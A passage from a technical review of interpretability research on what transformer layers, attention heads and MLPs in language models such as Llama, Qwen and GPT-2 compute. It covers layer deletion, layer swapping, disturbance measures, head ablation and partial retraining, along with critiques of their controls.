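To apply the narrower meaning, we need a way to recognise a change of format. A step can count as one if it works in much the same way whatever the surrounding text says. This is a better criterion than whether the input already determines the result, because the prompt also determines whether a pattern is ABBA, and detecting that pattern is more than a change of format.

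In early layers, joining the pieces of a word seems to depend little on the rest of the text. Busigin and Pinter used isolated words to find a direction in the residual stream that separates the most and least successful splits. In the third layer of Llama 2 7B, this direction ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 91% of the time for new words in Wikipedia sentences. The agreement between the two settings weakened in deeper layers as more context arrived.

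The narrower claim can still be true if these layers detokenize, but "preserve" is the wrong word for what they do, because the purpose of detokenization is to put information in a new form. The earlier of Bogdan's two peaks in Llama 3.3 70B also shows that relations can appear before the middle layers.

How much the last layers transform a representation, in the broader sense, depends on the reader. They make the next token much easier to read through the unembedding, but a trained linear reader may gain little, as with the science questions. They also preserve the input poorly. In Kaplan and colleagues' test with split words, the last piece's vector resembled the original word less and less after the middle layers, possibly because the model had begun to represent the next token instead.

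It is harder to say whether the last layers only change the format. Salfati's close linear fit to the last layer of Mistral 7B suggests a fairly simple conversion. However, late name movers add information to the final position that it may not have held before. A direct test would fit a single map from a middle layer's stream to the final stream on one kind of text, then apply that map to another kind of text. If it predicted the next token almost as well as the full model, that would be good evidence that the late layers mostly convert what the middle layers have already computed.

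## Removing or retraining layers, sublayers and heads

To test whether a model depends on what a layer writes, researchers remove or alter part of the model and record what changes. Measuring the layer's output alone cannot show this. The results for the middle layers seem to conflict. Deleting one usually has little effect on the next-token prediction. But Zhang and colleagues found that removing middle layers disturbs later layers more than removing outer ones does, and both 2026 studies found that models get worse at maths when they lose the heads with high composition scores.

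Most of these results can be true together, because the experiments remove different parts of the model, measure different things afterwards and use different tasks.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Researchers delete a layer by passing the residual stream from the layer below straight to the layer above. Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining.

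The damage was worst at the two ends of the network. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, so the 72% to 95% range evidently excludes that layer. The models then spread their probability thinly over many words instead of getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Accuracy on three benchmarks followed the same pattern.

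Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. To see why, let f and g be the updates of two neighbouring layers, each a function of the stream it receives:

normal order: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

first layer of the pair deleted: h + g(h)

If neither update affects what the other layer computes, g(h + f(h)) equals g(h) and f(h + g(h)) equals f(h). The first two lines are then equal, while the third lacks f(h). Lad and colleagues suggest that some of a model's operations work in either order.

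In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) ran blocks of middle layers in random order, in reverse order or side by side on the same input, and performance declined gradually. Csordás and colleagues note that maths problems are the main exception in this and similar studies.

These results are evidence against the idea that each middle layer finishes a step that the next one depends on. They are weaker evidence about whether these layers transform representations, since several layers could each compute something new from the same input.

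Deletion may also exaggerate the importance of some layers, because it removes the constant part of an update along with the part that depends on the text. Suppose a layer adds (5, 1) for one token and (5, −1) for another. The 5 carries no information about the token, but later layers were trained with it present. Replacing both updates with their average, (5, 0), would remove only the informative part. Lad and colleagues chose deletion over averaging to keep the results comparable with those from their swaps.

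The choice between deleting a layer and replacing its output with an average could matter most for the first layer. In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP helps create the very long first-token vector that later heads use as an attention sink, so deleting the first layer would also remove that vector. Repeating the experiments with average outputs instead of deletions would show how much of the damage from deleting layers at either end of the model comes from lost information.

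### Effects on later layers and later tokens

Csordás and colleagues looked inside the model as well as at its predictions. They skipped one layer and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

disturbance = length of (normal update − update after the intervention) ÷ length of normal update

If a layer normally adds (4, 0) and now adds (4, 3), its disturbance is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half disturbed later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. But the late layers were about as important for the final probabilities as the early ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers do useful work mostly independently of one another.

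They also tested whether a layer's computation at one token affects later tokens. They skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured changes only after that position, so any effect had to pass through attention. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few near the very top.

This suggests that late layers write little that later tokens use, but they may still fetch information that earlier layers wrote. Csordás and colleagues tested this more directly in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the stream at one position with an average stream from many GSM8K tokens. If the replacement changes the answer, the layers above must still have been using that token.

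On a simple arithmetic question, replacing the tokens' residual streams affected the answer only until about the middle of the model. The result was less clear on a question that required combining two facts, but replacing streams in the second half again had little effect. In these examples, attention apparently did most of the necessary routing in the first half. This is evidence against the claim that late layers route information, but it comes from only two prompts. The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small do copy names in its last few layers.

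### Four ways to remove a layer's contribution

Zhang and colleagues used the same disturbance ratio with four interventions:

| Intervention | What they changed | What a large disturbance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | Skipped a layer during both the prompt and the answer | Later layers depend on it in some way |
| Prompt-only ablation | Skipped the layer while the model processed the prompt, then restored it | What it wrote in the prompt affects the answer |
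| Direct removal | Subtracted the layer's update from the input of one later layer and recomputed only that layer | The later layer responds directly to that update |
| Direct removal, later positions | Did the same but measured only later generated tokens | The update still matters as the answer continues |

In all four tests on Qwen3-8B, removing middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. Zhang and colleagues report the same general pattern in the four other models. The sensitive region was narrow in Qwen3-4B and wider in Qwen3-14B, while in Gemma 3 12B sensitivity varied from layer to layer.

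The third test, direct removal, is especially useful because it recomputes one layer at a time, so changes do not build up through the network. In full ablation, a later layer may change only because earlier layers have changed.

### Why deletion and disturbance disagree

Deleting a middle layer can do little harm even if the layer has a large effect on later updates, because later layers may compensate for its absence. Suppose the stream is (1, 0). Layer A adds (0, 1), giving (1, 1). Layer B then adds 1 to the first number and, if the second number is below 1, raises it to 1, so the output is (2, 1) with or without layer A.

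| | Update from A | Update from B | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| A removed | None | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The disturbance in B is 1, so the change has the same length as the normal update. But the final stream is identical, so the prediction cannot change. Real models also contain backups. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy a name when the usual name movers are disabled. A high disturbance can therefore indicate repair as well as damage.

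Disturbance also cannot measure what the last layer does, because no layers come after it. The second-to-last layer can disturb only one other layer. A measure based only on downstream layers will therefore miss the contribution of a late layer that turns a good internal representation into a good prediction. The deletion experiments directly measure the effect of removing such a layer.

The first layer is harder to explain. When researchers delete a layer, the change in the final stream has two parts:

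change in final stream = deleted update + sum of the changes in all later updates

The residual stream grows rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B, so an early update is probably a small part of the final stream. If deleting the first layer of such a model ruins its predictions, most of the damage must come from changes to later updates. Deleting the first layer should therefore change those updates substantially, and Csordás and colleagues do report strong effects from early layers.

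The two papers combine measurements across positions differently, which could explain part of this disagreement. Csordás and colleagues took the largest disturbance over all positions and prompts. For the two ablation tests, Zhang and colleagues, according to their appendix, averaged each layer's updates over positions before comparing them. If an intervention changes one position's update by (3, 0) and another's by (−3, 0), the average does not change. A layer that affects different tokens in different ways could therefore appear unimportant.

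The direct-removal tests don't have this problem, since Zhang and colleagues computed the disturbance at each position before averaging. But their result may depend on the direction of the update they removed. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and an earlier layer contributed (5, 0) of it. Subtracting that contribution leaves (5, 0), which RMSNorm rescales to the same vector as before, so the later layer's attention receives the same input and writes the same update. Subtracting a contribution of (0, 5) from a stream of (10, 5) does change the rescaled vector.

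Subtracting updates that point along the stream will therefore tend to cause less disturbance. In the Qwen models, most of these updates come from the outer layers, so the lower disturbance from those layers may partly be the same finding as Zhang and colleagues' cosine results. Researchers could check this by subtracting artificial updates that match the real ones in length and in cosine with the stream but otherwise have random directions.

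The studies agree more about the later layers. Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the second half of the model had little influence on future tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found the strongest influence in a region that ends before the last layers. The studies disagree mainly about how much the first few layers matter to the layers above them.

### How the task changes which layers matter

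Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time and compared results across tasks and scoring methods. Some tests scored which of several given answers the model assigned the highest probability, while others required it to generate an answer.

The best comparison of scoring methods uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, because only the scoring changes. With likelihood scoring, removing layers near the input did the most damage to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. When the models had to generate answers, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops in performance. How important a layer seems can therefore depend on the scoring method.

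The other tests varied the task as well:

| Task | Scoring | Model | Where removal did most damage | Largest reported drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday continuations) | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 0.3 |
| MathQA (multiple-choice maths) | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers, with some losses in the middle | 0.06 |
| Finding the value stored with a key | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | First few layers | 0.8 |
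| Finding the value stored with a key | Likelihood | LLaMA 7B | First two layers, with smaller drops at layers 8 and 10 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | Generation | Qwen3-8B | Particular layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | More than 0.5 |
| GSM8K with written-out reasoning | Generation | Llama 3.1 8B | Early and middle layers | 0.6 or more |

Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends heavily on deeper layers, but they attribute most of the losses in their Llama results to early and middle layers. Even in Qwen3-8B, one of the three most sensitive layers was layer 6 of 36. Saying that reasoning needs more of the network would be safer than saying it happens in the deep layers.

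On questions from OpenBookQA, a school science test, removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B did less harm when the prompt included supporting evidence. This was especially true of the middle and later layers, possibly because they help recall the facts when the prompt does not supply them.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that middle layers seemed redundant in earlier studies because the tasks did not require enough integration of information. The contrast between HellaSwag and GSM8K is consistent with this, but it could also have a cause unrelated to reasoning, since small errors can build up during generation in a way they don't in likelihood scoring.

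Deleting a layer can severely damage a long answer even if it has only a modest effect on each token. If the deletion leaves the top prediction unchanged 95% of the time, the upper end of Lad and colleagues' range, and errors are independent, the chance of generating 100 tokens without a single change is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Many changes would be harmless rewordings, but one wrong number early in a solution can make the rest of it wrong.

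A useful control would be a long generation task that requires little reasoning, such as repeating a 200-token passage. If removing middle layers damaged maths answers much more than copied passages of the same length, accumulated errors would be a less likely explanation for the damage to maths.

Harder problems also do not seem to shift the work to later layers. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score for Llama 3.1 70B, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens:

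depth score = sum of (layer number × effect) ÷ sum of effects

If only layers 10 and 20 have an effect, and layer 10's is three times as large, the score is 12.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. This does not support the idea that models solve harder problems by using more of their later layers, but each level had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small shift.

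### Removing attention or MLP blocks

Deleting a whole layer removes both of its sublayers, which may not be equally important. He, Sun and colleagues (2024) separated them in *What Matters in Transformers?*. They removed either eight attention blocks or eight MLP blocks, choosing those that changed the stream's direction least, and measured average accuracy on a set of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks:

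| Model | Full model | Without eight attention blocks | Without eight MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

Mistral 7B lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy without the attention blocks and 16.9 points without the MLPs. Each MLP in that model has about four times as many weights as an attention block, so the comparison is not entirely even, but the loss in accuracy was about 28 times as large.

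The dispensable attention blocks were mostly in the later layers. This matches the sharp drop in the relative size of attention updates that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. It is also consistent with their finding that replacing earlier tokens' residual streams in the second half of the model has little effect. Only attention can route information between tokens, so if a model can lose much of its late attention and still answer correctly, its late layers cannot be doing much routing that the task requires, though their MLPs may still matter.

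The conclusion holds only for the blocks that He and colleagues selected and the tasks they used. Song and colleagues found an exception in the last layer of Qwen3-8B. When the model generated answers to GSM8K problems, removing certain single heads in that layer reduced accuracy by about 0.6, while removing most of the others did little or no harm. The heads that did the most harm when removed tended to be in the same groups, where heads share keys and values. A few heads can therefore be essential for a particular task even when their layer's attention looks unimportant on average.

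Separating the sublayers also helps explain why removing the first layer is so damaging. In some models, the first layer's MLP works as an extension of the embedding. Experiments that disable only attention heads leave this MLP intact, so they could show that early heads matter little even in a model that fails completely without its first layer.

### Removing heads in order of their scores

Both 2026 studies tested whether heads with high composition scores matter more than others. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the result with removing them in five random orders. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they removed experts instead. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical.

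The damaged model had to predict each token of the intact model's answer, so an early mistake could not change the text that followed. In all four models, the probabilities changed more when synergistic components were removed first than when components were removed at random, and accumulated errors cannot explain this difference.

In a second experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to some of the heads' weights instead of removing heads, then measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic 25% of heads and least when it affected the redundant ones, with randomly chosen heads in between.

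Zhang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with composition-oriented heads, starting with preservation-oriented heads, or in random order, and tested accuracy on GSM8K. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell fastest when composition-oriented heads went first and slowest when preservation-oriented heads did. The other four models also lost accuracy faster with composition-oriented heads removed first than with preservation-oriented heads removed first. Removing composition-oriented heads first usually reduced accuracy faster than random removal too, but this difference was less consistent.

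These are good controls for the number of heads removed, and their agreement makes the basic result more credible. The scores evidently identify heads important for these tasks, but it is less clear what we can infer from them about depth.

The main problem with the head experiment is that Zhang and colleagues left out the first and last layers to avoid confusing internal computation with processing of the input or output. Their choice is reasonable for that purpose, but it prevents the experiment from comparing middle layers with the outermost ones. It also excludes the layer of Qwen3-8B in which Song and colleagues found heads that GSM8K accuracy depends on.

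Random removal does not control for depth either. If composition-oriented heads are concentrated in the middle, removing them first takes many heads from the same few layers. Random removal spreads the losses across the model, so the remaining heads in each layer may compensate. A better control would remove the same number of heads from each layer as the targeted order does, but choose them at random within the layer. If the targeted order still did more damage, the score would reflect more than a head's location.

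Preservation-oriented heads may also differ from other heads in how much they write to the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues standardised every series of norms before scoring it, so a head that writes almost nothing can score as high or as low as one that writes a lot. If preservation-oriented heads write shorter vectors, removing them would do less damage for that reason alone. Matching heads by the average length of their updates would rule this out.

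Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say that damage to redundant heads should have little effect because redundancy makes a system robust. That is true if a copy of the information survives. But if two heads write the same information, both will tend to rank as redundant, and an experiment that disables the most redundant 25% of heads may disable both, leaving no copy. The small effect could then mean that the task did not need that information much.

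### Training only half of the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether training synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its attention heads, which were either the most synergistic, the most redundant or randomly chosen.

The experiments used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own answers to problems from the MATH training set and received rewards for good ones. The reinforcement learning ran for 5,000 steps with eight attempts per step, and the team repeated each condition five times.

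With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues express the advantage as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups and corrects for small samples:

| Comparison | Hedges' g | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic half against random half | 1.4 | 0.0 to 2.8 |
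| Synergistic half against redundant half | 5.0 | 2.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation for two groups of five. The advantage of synergistic heads over redundant heads is clear, but their advantage over random heads is only just distinguishable from zero. The comparison with random heads matters more for the claim that synergistic heads are especially trainable, because a large gap between synergistic and redundant heads could also arise if the redundant heads were unusually hard to train.

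Hedges' g measures the improvement relative to the variation within each group, so it does not give the gain in percentage points. If accuracy within each group had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a g of 5.0 would mean a difference of about 2.8 points, and a g of 1.4 would mean about 0.8 points. If the runs varied less, the same values of g would represent smaller gains.

For each reinforcement-learning run, the team reported whichever of six checkpoints from the second half of training had the highest accuracy on MATH. This makes every group look better than it would at a fixed stopping point, and could favour a group whose accuracy fluctuates more during training. Reporting the final checkpoint, or choosing one with a separate set of problems, would avoid this bias.

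Supervised fine-tuning produced no significant difference between the three groups. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this kind of training encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the model, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which depends on the synergistic heads. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different data, and five runs could easily be too few to detect a modest effect. Training on the same problems with both methods would be a fairer test. Testing on a different kind of reasoning would also help, since the reinforcement-learning experiment took its training and test problems from the same benchmark.

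Results from a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a layer's location can matter after supervised training too. Song and colleagues took this model, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B, and replaced the attention output matrix in one layer with the original Llama version. GSM8K accuracy fell by up to 0.06 when the replaced matrix was in an early or middle layer, but was relatively stable when it was in a later layer.

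When the replacements were cumulative, the first few lowered accuracy by up to 0.4, and accuracy then moved towards that of the original model. Part of this drop may come from combining matrices that were not trained to work together. The single-layer results are therefore better evidence, and they point to early as well as middle layers.

None of these experiments controls for depth. Training the synergistic half mostly means training heads in the middle layers, so the benefit could come from their position rather than their synergy. To separate the two explanations, one could train the more synergistic half of the heads within every layer and compare the result with training the less synergistic half.

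### Why necessary components need not transform anything

Even with ideal controls, removal would measure how much a model's performance depends on a component, not what the component does. Heads that only copy information can be essential, as previous-token heads are for induction. A large drop in performance after removing a head is therefore no reason to classify it as transforming representations.

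It is just as easy to overlook a computation that a layer does perform. In the example with layers A and B, A computes the second number in every normal run, but removing A leaves the final stream unchanged because B can compute it too. Someone who removed one layer at a time would conclude that the model needs neither layer for the second number, but removing both computations would eliminate it.

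Other layers can also take over routing when one is removed. To find the value stored with a key, a model has to move information from the stored pair to the position where it answers. Song and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could still do this almost perfectly after any single layer beyond the first few was removed. A later layer may well move the information, with others able to replace it. In the older LLaMA 7B, removing layer 8 or layer 10 did reduce accuracy, but individual heads in layer 8 accounted for at most 0.05 each.

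Fine-tuning has the same limitation. Reinforcement learning can improve a head by changing where it attends while leaving its OV matrix almost unchanged. Accuracy would then rise because the head copies more useful information, even though it computes nothing new.

Replacing a component with one that can only copy or preserve information would be more informative. For a head, researchers could keep its attention pattern but replace its OV matrix with the best available copying map, which could still change the directions that carry the information in the stream. If the model still worked, routing would be enough to explain the head's contribution. If it failed, and restoring the original matrix repaired it, the head would probably be doing more than copying. For an MLP, linear replacements such as Balogh's come closest to this test. In his GPT-2 and Pythia models, the replacements that harmed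 performance most were near the first and last layers.
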